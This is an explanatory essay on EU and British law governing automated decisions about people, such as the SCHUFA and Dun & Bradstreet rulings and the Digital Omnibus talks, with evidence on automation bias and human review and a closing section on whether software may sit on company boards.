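The warehouse would struggle to use any of the exceptions. European regulators interpret "necessary" strictly, so an organisation can't rely on the contract exception if a less intrusive method would work as well. They suggest that an employer might qualify if it receives tens of thousands of applications for one post and can't sift them by hand. A warehouse with a few dozen absence cases a week could have its managers read the files. The regulators also doubt that workers can consent freely, because they may fear the consequences of refusing. For the remaining exception, a legislature would have to pass a national law authorising such decisions.

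Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health data, need either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A program that read the reason for each absence so that it could leave out sick leave would be using health data, so these stricter rules would apply. Awkwardly, they might not apply to the warehouse's software, which counts every absence alike.

### A ban or a right to object

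Article 22 is worded as a right and appears in the GDPR's chapter on people's rights, so a company could argue that it may let a computer decide until somebody objects. Some other rights in the chapter apply only when a person invokes them. For example, a company has to give people a copy of their data only if they ask.

The exception for consent, however, suggests that Article 22 is a general prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. If silence were enough to make an automated decision lawful, companies would have little reason to ask for explicit consent first. The regulators, acting together as the Article 29 Working Party, adopted this reading in guidelines they revised in February 2018.

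The Court of Justice of the European Union agreed in December 2023. The law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which an individual does not have to invoke. An organisation therefore needs an exception before its computer makes the first decision, and a regulator can act even if nobody has complained.

### What the human has to do

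The regulators' guidelines require human oversight to be meaningful, not a token gesture. Otherwise, a company could avoid the ban on solely automated decisions by having someone click to approve each one. The person overseeing a decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and must consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies computer-generated profiles without any real influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

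The warehouse manager had the authority to refuse the dismissal, but he could not have considered all the relevant data in ten seconds, so under this test the dismissal counts as an automated decision.

The regulators' test also affects how much work a company can give its reviewers, although it doesn't mention time. If each file takes fifteen minutes, the manager who gets 60 flags every Friday would need 15 hours to review them instead of one.

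The guidelines don't bind the courts, and a regulator can't apply the test without records of what the manager looked at.

### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) observes that the Court of Justice's first chance to interpret Article 22 came from Germany. The case again concerned SCHUFA, which sells credit scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a person the court calls OQ after SCHUFA had supplied negative information. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and wanted it to delete some that was allegedly wrong.

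SCHUFA disclosed the score and described in general terms how it calculated scores, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to act against the company. OQ sued the authority, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision.

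In CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the judges held that it could, if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. They went through the conditions of the article in turn:

1. The word "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a calculation about someone's ability to pay.
2. SCHUFA's calculation was automated, and it was profiling.
3. The score had a significant effect, because a low one led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases.

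The third step required the most argument because a score has no effect until somebody uses it. The judges accepted the Wiesbaden court's findings about how banks behaved, and they treated the score and its use as closely connected.

They also worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its calculation. The bank would have to explain the refusal, but it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The applicant could ask both companies and still not learn why the score was low.

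In 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted SCHUFA's argument that its customers made the decisions. Since the 2023 judgment, earlier stages of a process can fall under Article 22 even if a person makes the final decision. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets the judgment the same way, because bank staff, even if they were involved, followed the score in nearly every case.

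Under the ruling, a scoring company's legal position can depend on how its customers use its scores. The data protection lawyers Ruth Boardman and Nils Lölfing write in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* that a credit agency itself makes the automated decision when lenders rely heavily on its scores. Suppose an agency sells the same score to two banks. One refuses everybody below 500, while the other reads each applicant's payslips and often lends to people who score 450. The agency has made an automated decision in the first case but probably not in the second, although its calculation was identical. It has to find out how its customers use its scores, or assume that Article 22 applies to every score it sells.

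The court did not set a percentage at which a lender starts to draw strongly on a score. It left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German legal provision on scoring could count as an authorisation under the second exception, though it had serious doubts about that provision.

### An employer who follows a score

SCHUFA was about lending, but *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, by the barristers' chambers Cloisters, includes employment among the fields where automated decisions are now established. Dutch courts have applied Article 22 to Uber and Ola drivers. The reasoning in SCHUFA fits other employers who follow a score, since a dismissal affects someone at least as much as a refused loan.

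Suppose the manager with 60 flags checks four files properly and approves the other 56 because the software flagged them. In those 56 cases the employer draws strongly on the flag, so the flag is arguably the decision. The employer would then need one of the three exceptions, despite the manager's approval.

A supplier of attendance software may be in a different position from SCHUFA, which collects data for its own business and decides how to use it. The supplier usually handles the data on the employer's instructions, so the employer remains responsible for the calculation as well as the dismissal. If the employer instead buys a reliability score from an agency that keeps files on workers across an industry, the agency is in much the same position as SCHUFA.

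The rate at which a manager agrees with the software can be a misleading measure of reliance. Suppose one manager studies 60 flagged files and agrees with 57 of the flags because the software is usually right, while another approves all 60 without reading the files. They agree with the software 95% and 100% of the time, and a court could easily consider both rates "almost all cases". Records of time spent, documents opened and questions asked of workers would distinguish the two managers much better.

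An employer who loses on this point has broken the GDPR, but the regulation doesn't itself make the dismissal void. The worker can complain to a regulator and claim compensation for harm the breach caused. National employment law determines whether she gets her job back.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the organisation must explain

After SCHUFA settled who might owe an explanation, the Court of Justice had yet to decide what the explanation must contain. Article 15 of the GDPR lets a person subject to an automated decision ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court interpreted those words on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, which concerned the Austrian branch of the credit information business Dun & Bradstreet.

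A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet indicated poor creditworthiness. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given CK meaningful information about the assessment's logic, or a good enough reason for withholding it. CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce that ruling. The city refused because it thought Dun & Bradstreet had already done enough, and the dispute went back to court.

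The Court of Justice held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to CK's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because few people could use either to challenge a decision. The judges suggested that an organisation might instead tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

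An explanation like that would have exposed the mistake at the warehouse. The employer could tell the worker that the software dismisses anyone with more than eight absences, that it counted nine for her, and that she would have kept her job with eight or fewer. She would know that three of the nine were protected leave. She would be unlikely to find the same error in a page of source code.

A learning program is harder to explain in this way. Suppose it combines 200 facts about each worker, and any one of 30 small changes would have saved a dismissed worker's job. Her employer could cite one that sounds harmless, such as two fewer late arrivals, without mentioning that working nearer home would also have been enough. The explanation would be true, but it would hide the factor she might want to contest.

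Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrets. The court ruled that a company that believes the information is protected must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides in each case whether secrecy outweighs the person's right to an explanation. Austrian law could not, as a general rule, deny access whenever disclosure would reveal a trade secret.

The right to this kind of explanation depends on Article 22. If the manager really examines each file, the dismissal isn't solely automated, and the employer may not have to explain how the software works. The worker could still ask for the data the employer holds about her, including the nine absences.

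### Britain permits most automated decisions

Britain kept the GDPR's text as domestic law when it left the European Union. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which received royal assent in June 2025, replaces Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Under these, an organisation no longer needs an exception to let a computer make a significant decision, unless the decision uses sensitive data. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

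The British warehouse could therefore let its software send the dismissal letter without anyone's approval, though it would still have to obey employment law, including the law on protected leave. For most decisions, Britain has replaced the ban on relying solely on software with a right to have the decision reviewed.

The Act improves on the old text in one way, by defining the term that caused the most trouble. A decision is solely automated if there is no *meaningful human involvement* in taking it, and organisations must consider how far the decision came from profiling. This puts much of the regulators' test into the statute. But the Act also lets a minister specify which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful, in regulations that Parliament must approve, so a government could either exclude or accept the ten-second click.

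Quebec also has no list of exceptions, as Mondaq's article notes in comparing it with the GDPR. A business there must tell people when it has made a decision about them by computer alone, and let them give their observations to an employee who can review the decision. Unlike the British rule, this applies even if the decision isn't significant.

### The Commission's proposal of November 2025

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Union's data laws. It would have reworded Article 22, replacing the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that organisations may make such decisions only where one of the three exceptions applies. The exception for contracts would also have applied "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

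AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a move away from the general ban. That overstates the first change, because a rule that allows something in only three cases still forbids it in all others. The new wording might even have removed the old doubt about whether someone had to object for the ban to apply.

The second change was more important. Under the regulators' strict reading, a bank with ten loan officers may find it hard to show that an automated refusal is necessary, because an officer could have read the application. Under the Commission's wording, the bank would only have to show that it needed to make a decision about the loan, even if an officer could have made it. Every lender needs to make such decisions, so the exception might cover most of the cases the ban was meant for.

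| | GDPR since 2018 | Commission's proposal, 2025 | British Act, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting point** | Forbidden, with three exceptions | Allowed only under three exceptions | Allowed, except for some uses of sensitive data |
| **If a person could have decided instead** | Counts against using the contract exception | Makes no difference to that exception | Makes no difference |
| **Human intervention on request** | Under the contract and consent exceptions | The same | For all significant automated decisions |

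Under the Commission's wording, the warehouse could have used the contract exception much more easily. It could argue that an employment contract can't work unless somebody or something decides what to do about repeated absences. The worker could still object that dismissing her was not necessary for *performing* the contract, since the dismissal ended it. The Commission's wording would not have settled that argument.

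### The Council and Parliament

The proposal can become law only if the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, and the European Parliament agree on a text. The Council seems to have dropped the changes to Article 22 early. The digital rights network EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), published in March, reported that a Council compromise text appeared to have removed the amendments to the structure of the article. A June note from the country chairing the talks, Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), lists the measures that the compromise would keep in the GDPR, and none of them concerns automated decisions.

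According to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026), ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating mandate on 21 October 2026, two weeks after discussing an earlier compromise without adopting it. The law firm Lewis Silkin, in its *Digital Rulebook* (2026), and SCL, a society for technology lawyers, both summarise the mandate and describe changes to the rules on breach notifications, excessive requests and research, but none to Article 22. The Council therefore probably wants to keep the present article, since lawyers might leave a small amendment out of a summary but would be unlikely to overlook a new rule on automated decisions.

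The mandate could still bring more personal data into the systems that make decisions. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that the privacy organisation noyb objects to a provision that, on noyb's reading, would generally make it lawful to process personal data in connection with AI. Even then, a company would need an exception under Article 22 before a program trained on that data could dismiss anyone on its own. If noyb is right, Article 22 would matter more, because fewer restrictions would apply to the use of data before a decision is made.

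Parliament had not adopted a position by 10 November 2026, when Lewis Silkin published its summary, so negotiations could not begin. Its civil liberties and industry committees had published a joint draft report in June. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), the draft largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft by the civil liberties committee. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package. According to noyb, most members of the centre-right European People's Party lean towards looser digital rules, while the centre-left wants to keep the present ones and far-right groups increasingly oppose the proposals. Parliament could still revise Article 22 by restoring the Commission's wording. EU leaders want to finish all their simplification packages by the end of 2027.

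### Whether to loosen the rule

People who want looser rules can point to the cost of human involvement that changes nothing. Suppose a lender receives 100,000 applications a year and pays staff to spend ten minutes on each. That takes about 16,700 hours, or roughly ten full-time employees. If those employees follow the score in almost every case, borrowers pay for ten people who rarely help anyone. The lender could instead let the computer make the first decision and have the same staff handle complaints. With 4,000 complaints a year, they would have about four hours for each.

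The uncertainty also does harm. A company can't tell from SCHUFA whether it draws strongly on a score that it follows in 80% of cases. It may add a token reviewer, which helps nobody, or give up a program that would have made fewer mistakes than its staff. The Commission's proposal would have reduced this harm for companies with contracts, because the contract exception would often have covered their decisions even if they were solely automated.

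Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argues that the Council is giving more power to the regulators whose "maximalist readings" made reform necessary. This criticism applies better to the regulators' strict view of what is necessary for a contract than to their view that Article 22 is a prohibition, which the Court of Justice adopted. Article 22 says only "necessary", and the court did not have to decide in SCHUFA how strictly to read that word.

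The main argument against loosening Article 22 is that a review after the decision helps only the people who ask for one. Suppose 2,000 of the lender's refusals are wrong and a quarter of those applicants ask for a review. Even perfect reviews would correct 500 mistakes and leave 1,500. A clerk who read every file might have caught more, but a clerk who followed the score would have caught almost none. Whether to loosen the rule therefore depends partly on whether companies can be made to review cases properly before they decide, which is the purpose of the regulators' test.

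The lender would also have no duty to spend the savings on better reviews. It could dismiss eight of the ten employees and leave the other two about 50 minutes for each complaint. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* calls Article 22 one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions.

Nobody has good figures for these trade-offs. In its June note, the Council's presidency complained that the package lacked an impact assessment, and it warned against using a simplification exercise to revise the GDPR's core principles. An assessment could have estimated how many automated refusals are wrong, how many people challenge them and how often a human reviewer changes the result. Without those figures, the Commission could not show that the savings from the wider exception would outweigh the harm to the people refused.

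## 2013 to 2026: what happens when a person must approve the computer's decision

The European regulators' test for human involvement assumes that someone with enough authority and information will catch a computer's mistakes. Researchers have examined this assumption in experiments. There is also evidence from two American agencies where faulty software gave staff wrong results about real people.

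Many other governments have relied on the same assumption. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Twenty, all laws or bills, restrict decisions made "solely" by a computer, as Article 22 does. Fourteen stress that a person must keep discretion over the outcome. Ten of these concern risk scores in American criminal justice and child protection, where officials and suppliers answered criticism by pointing out that staff could override the score. The remaining seven require "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines it precisely.

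Green found the clearest flaws in the restrictions on solely automated decisions. They don't affect most of the controversial government algorithms, because people already use the output of those as advice and make the final decision themselves. Where a restriction does apply, it gives the agency a reason to pay someone to approve whatever the computer produces, because that is enough to satisfy the restriction's wording.

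Green thought the other policies would disappoint too, because most research suggests that people are bad at judging when a computer is wrong. Some defer to it, while others override it and make the decision worse. American judges, for example, often detain defendants who are recommended for release based on a risk score, and several studies found that judges treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Green also pointed out that agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions.

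His other main objection is that a human in the process makes bad software look safe. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replied that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so if it may not change any, there is no reason to show it to judges.

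He proposed that an agency be required to justify in writing why an algorithm suits a decision, with evidence that the planned human oversight works. The agency could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the justification. Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German economic research institute ZEW, also wanted human oversight to be tested, and said nobody should rely on it if the tests showed that it failed to prevent harm or made the harm worse.

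### Experiments with wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it enough. Researchers usually measure it by giving people some incorrect advice and counting how many follow it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. They saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

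Training doctors to use AI doesn't seem to prevent the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that included judging the output of language models, the programs behind chatbots. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. Both groups had the chatbot's recommendations, so the trial doesn't show whether the flawed advice was worse than none.

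An earlier trial, published in 2024, did have such a group. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that 50 American-style attending physicians and residents took part.

Doctors who could use a language model had a median score of 76%, and those who could not had 74%, a difference that may be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a newer trial, from 2026, in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors with AI were still not clearly better than the AI alone.

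Chanda, Wies and colleagues found a larger benefit in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). They built CORA, a language model that looks up medical sources and cites them. Forty-six doctors each answered 16 questions about skin disease, first alone and then after seeing CORA's answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

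The citations helped when CORA was right and hurt when it was wrong. In 23 cases, a doctor who had started with the right answer judged that a citation supported CORA's wrong answer, and the doctor switched in 15 of them. When no citation seemed to support the wrong answer, doctors switched in 2 of 25 cases. The researchers did not assign citations at random, so harder questions may explain part of the difference. Still, a dismissal notice that cites the attendance policy could mislead a manager in the same way.

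Hiring experiments come closer to management decisions. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose between job applicants with the help of simulated AI recommendations. The applicants were equally qualified men of different races, and the jobs ranged from systems analyst to housekeeper (University of Washington, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds*, 2025). Without AI, or with neutral AI, participants chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants tended to favour it too, choosing the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time (*BiasLab*, 2026).

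Professionals did not do much better in an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They gave 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany advice from either a fair AI or a discriminatory one. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI was biased. They often rejected it, but this did not filter out the discrimination. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) adds that the fair AI reduced gender bias, which the human overseers had not done, but did not eliminate it.

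*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people on Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. These workers earned more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the task. The four studies that found no automation bias all used experts on tasks that suited their work. These differences in participants and tasks may explain some of the worst results, though not those of the radiologists, who were experts reading mammograms.

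### Allegheny County: workers who corrected a faulty score

In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced software to help child-welfare staff decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. It gave each case a score from 1 to 20, based on public records about the family. If the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home scored 18 or more, the software labelled an investigation mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip it.

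A technical fault then made some database searches return zeros, so the software showed some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had seen and done. Deliberately showing staff wrong scores about real children in an experiment would have been unethical.

Workers investigated 66% of all cases with a mandatory label, but only 57% of those labeled by mistake. They were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. Social workers later opened a case in more than half of the investigations where the score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

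 Those outcomes come from visits to the families, so the workers' doubts about the low scores had a real basis.

The workers did not follow the software blindly, although they still investigated more than half of the cases with a mistaken label, and the recalculated score is itself only a prediction. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest this was because staff could open the original records, which still held the correct facts, had time to do so, and had learned to make these decisions before the software arrived. It is uncertain whether people hired later would do as well.

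The software showed workers only a score. If it had also listed the facts behind the score, they might have noticed the zeros, but they might also have decided that they didn't need to open the records.

### Michigan: fraud findings with and without an investigator

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to find fraud in unemployment benefit claims and impose penalties. It decided many cases alone and referred others to an investigator. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that a first check of some of the fraud findings showed that 93% of those checked were wrong.

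The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results of the agency's review of 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The computer alone had made 40,195 of them, and the agency reversed 85% of those. Investigators had handled the other 22,589, and the agency reversed 44%. That makes about 34,200 and 9,900 reversals, which fits the total of about 44,000 in WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017).

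The gap between 85% and 44% doesn't measure how much the investigators improved decisions, because MiDAS did not refer cases at random and may have sent them those with stronger evidence of fraud. The agency was also reviewing its own work. In most reversals, the claimant had still received too much money but had not intended to commit fraud.

An error rate of 44% is still very high for cases that a person handled. In an earlier announcement, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency explained why it had reversed 6,872 findings that staff had some part in making. In 72% of them, it had averaged a claimant's wages over a quarter, much as Robodebt averaged annual income. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the agency's practice.

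An investigator who used the same averages would reach the same wrong result as the computer, even after a whole day on the file. In another 15% of the reversals, the agency reversed its finding after contacting the claimant and learning something new. A telephone call before the finding might have prevented those errors. According to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, MiDAS also had a problem importing data, so it often accused people based on incomplete information.

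In August 2015, the agency stopped issuing computer-only fraud findings and let only trained staff decide whether a claimant had committed fraud. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the agency announced a settlement that made this change binding. This gave Michigan a reservation rule, but the rule would not have prevented the errors caused by averaging wages unless the agency had also stopped averaging them.

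### Counting errors and counting wrongful dismissals

A reviewer can make more mistakes than the software and still protect workers. Suppose the warehouse's software flags 1,000 workers for dismissal over several years, and 100 of the flags are wrong. A manager reviews every flag and cancels 40 of the wrong ones, but also cancels 45 of the 900 right ones. The manager has made 105 mistakes, counting the 60 wrong flags approved, but 60 people wrongly lose their jobs instead of the 100 who would have without review.

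| | Software alone | With the manager's review |
|---|---|---|
| **Workers wrongly dismissed** | 100 | 100 − 40 = 60 |
| **Right flags wrongly cancelled** | 0 | 5% of 900 = 45 |
| **Total errors** | 100 | 105 |

The manager saved 40 people from wrongful dismissal but made 45 new errors, which let people keep jobs that they should have lost under the company's rule. In a study that counted only total errors, he would appear to have made things slightly worse. The review is worthwhile if a wrongful dismissal is more than 45/40 = 1.125 times as bad as a wrongly cancelled flag, and most people would probably say that it is much worse.

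In medicine, the same figures could support the opposite conclusion. If the flags were for suspected cancer, the reviewer would spare 40 healthy patients further tests but miss 45 cancers.

The manager showed some judgement in choosing which flags to cancel. He cancelled 85 and spared 40 wrongly flagged workers, whereas choosing 85 at random would have spared only eight or nine. The fall in wrongful dismissals doesn't by itself prove that he examined anything, because cancelling any flags tends to reduce wrongful dismissals.

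These rates are invented, but we can compare them with real ones calculated from the counts Chanda and colleagues published. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the doctors finished with the right answer in 31 of those, or 34%. They finished with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions where CORA was right, or 10%. On this test, the doctors and CORA together made 128 errors, far fewer than the 215 the doctors made alone but more than the 92 CORA made alone.

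Review is harder to justify on accuracy when the software is better. If only 20 of the 1,000 flags were wrong, the same manager would catch 8 of them and wrongly cancel 49 of the other 980. Errors would rise from 20 to 61, and review would be justified only if a wrongful dismissal were more than six times as bad as a wrongly cancelled flag.

It also matters what the company would have done without the software. Suppose managers working from the personnel files alone would have wrongly dismissed 50 people. Review cuts the software's wrongful dismissals from 100 to 60, but that is still ten more than if the company had never bought the software. If the company bought it only because a manager would check its decisions, the promise of review has done harm, which is the danger Green describes.

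### What makes review effective

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which pathology experts made 560 assessments with AI advice. In 38 of them, about 7%, an expert abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong advice. Experts under time pressure did not do this more often, but their estimates were further from the truth. The results are only descriptive, because the researchers had too little usable data for the statistical tests they had planned.

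The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra work. Many approval screens probably make refusing harder than approving. If the warehouse manager can approve a dismissal with one click but has to write a paragraph to refuse it, the company is encouraging him to approve.

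A reviewer also needs evidence that doesn't come from the software. Allegheny's workers had the call and the original records, while many of Michigan's investigators relied on the same averaged wages as the computer. California's 2026 legislation on automated firing includes a duty to corroborate the computer's output. An explanation from the software is a poor substitute for independent evidence. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium*, biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

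Managers may decide better if they make a preliminary decision before seeing the computer's, as people did in experiments Green cites. At the warehouse, the manager could look at a worker's attendance and leave records and decide what to do before seeing the flag. This would take longer than checking the flag, and the company may have bought the software to avoid that work.

Another approach is to warn reviewers about doubtful advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of them with planted errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, and they scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. The ratings came from three other language models, so the improvement depended partly on more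 computer advice. If all the models made the same mistake, a wrong answer could be rated green.

A person who must approve a computer's decision has to be able to reject it in practice. A doctor who signs an insurer's refusals in batches may have the right to reject them but no chance to find out which ones he should reject. A manager who expects a reprimand each time he rejects the computer's decision has less authority than his job description suggests. In Allegheny County, by contrast, workers ignored a mandatory label in about a third of cases even though they needed a supervisor's approval to do so, which supervisors evidently gave often.

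An organisation has to record overrides to know whether they are any good. Green lists written reasons and supervisors' approval for overrides among the practices that researchers still need to evaluate. Requiring reasons only for overrides would make it easier to agree with the computer than to overrule it, so it would be better to ask for reasons for every decision, or at least for a random sample.

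Records show what a reviewer did, but not which mistakes the reviewer missed. To find out, the warehouse could copy the medical trials and mix 20 invented files with known errors into the manager's normal work, making sure that no real dismissal could result. If he approved 15 of them, he would be catching only a quarter of the errors, and the company would know this before a worker had to prove it in court. This would be an inexpensive way to do the testing that Green and Walter want.

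### Dignity and accountability

The calculation counts all 45 wrongly cancelled flags as errors, but managers may have cancelled some of them knowing that the flags were correct. Suppose a worker missed nine shifts, none of them protected, because she was looking after her dying father. Under the rule, she should lose her job, so a manager who lets her stay has cancelled a correct flag. An accuracy study would count his decision as an error, although many people would want managers to have this freedom.

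Lawmakers often justify requiring human involvement by appealing to dignity and rights. Green sees some merit in this. He cites a philosophical argument that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision raises ethical questions or depends on context, and research in which people found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them. Weizenbaum objected to the bases of a computer's decisions on similar grounds.

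But human review protects a worker's dignity only if someone really considers her case. A manager who approves the computer's decision with a ten-second click neither hears the warehouse worker nor weighs her circumstances, although her employer can then tell her that a person made the decision. Human review therefore needs as much of the manager's time to protect dignity as to ensure accuracy.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that someone can oversee a system effectively only if they have access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. According to the paper, this is equivalent to being morally responsible and having fitting intentions. If this is right, a manager who can't see the leave records can't catch the error, and it would be unfair to blame him for missing it.

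Organisations may blame the person who approved the decision anyway. Green describes how Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who criticised their "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the officers, because they had chosen to use the system.

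Green goes further and argues that human oversight would make leaders less accountable even if it reliably caught errors. That seems too strong, because the effect on accountability depends on what the reviewer can record and who gets to see the record. If the warehouse manager's log shows one hour to review 60 files, a dismissed worker's lawyer can use it to show that the company's timetable made proper review impossible.

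## 2014 to 2026: computers on company boards and AI systems that manage people

Someone above the warehouse manager decided that he would have an hour for 60 files. In a company, that kind of authority comes from the board of directors, which oversees the senior managers and answers to the shareholders. Many company laws allow only human beings to sit on a board. These reservation rules cover who holds the office but not each decision that person makes, so a director who follows a program's advice on everything still meets the requirement.

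### Who may be a director

Company lawyers distinguish a *natural person*, meaning a human being, from a *legal person*, meaning anything that can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. A company is a legal person, but a computer program is not a person in either sense.

Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, requires every director to be a natural person. The rule is in section 141 of its corporation law, in Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*. California and Nevada have the same requirement, according to Cal Corporate Law's *Why Your Next Director Might Not Be An LLC*, and Nevada's directors must also be at least 18. In Germany, the management board must lead a stock corporation on its own responsibility. Only a natural person with full legal capacity can be a member, according to the statute reproduced by ZAAR, a labour law institute in Munich.

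Britain is less strict. Until the *Companies Act 2006*, a British company could have other companies as its only directors. The Act requires at least one director to be a natural person, but the others may be companies or firms. Parliament voted in 2015 to ban corporate directors, with some exceptions. The law firm Browne Jacobson reported a few years later that the government had postponed the start of the ban several times.

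| | Who may be a director | May a company be one? |
|---|---|---|
| **Delaware, California, Nevada** | Natural persons | No |
| **Germany (management board)** | Natural persons with full legal capacity | No |
| **Britain, under the 2006 Act** | Natural and legal persons | Yes, alongside at least one natural person |
| **Kazakhstan** | Natural persons | No |

None of these laws allows a program to be a director, but the British rule could let software control a board indirectly. Suppose a board consists of one woman and two companies, and each company votes as its software recommends. The two companies can then outvote her. Each company must have a human director of its own, who could overrule the software, but the rule doesn't require that person to consider the question.

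Delaware's law may leave a gap too. It lets a company's founding document give the board's powers to some other "person or persons", without specifying "natural" persons, meaning humans. Read literally, this might allow the founders to give those powers to another company that lets software decide.

These rules do little to protect the dismissed warehouse worker, because a board of seven human directors could install software that dismisses people without anyone's approval and still comply with every law in the table.

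### How far directors may rely on software

Delaware directors can have other people run the business under their direction, and they can delegate almost all of their authority to committees of directors, according to Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141*. Company law therefore allows software to set prices and order stock under the board's general direction. But the statute gives the decision to approve a merger to the board, and directors who had agreed in advance to accept whatever a program recommended would arguably not have made that decision.

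Delaware also protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on reports from its officers, employees and carefully chosen advisers. An adviser has to be a person with relevant expertise, so a program doesn't qualify. If the finance director presents a program's valuation of a rival company, the board is relying on the finance director's report. Directors who asked a chatbot for the valuation themselves would have a weaker claim to protection.

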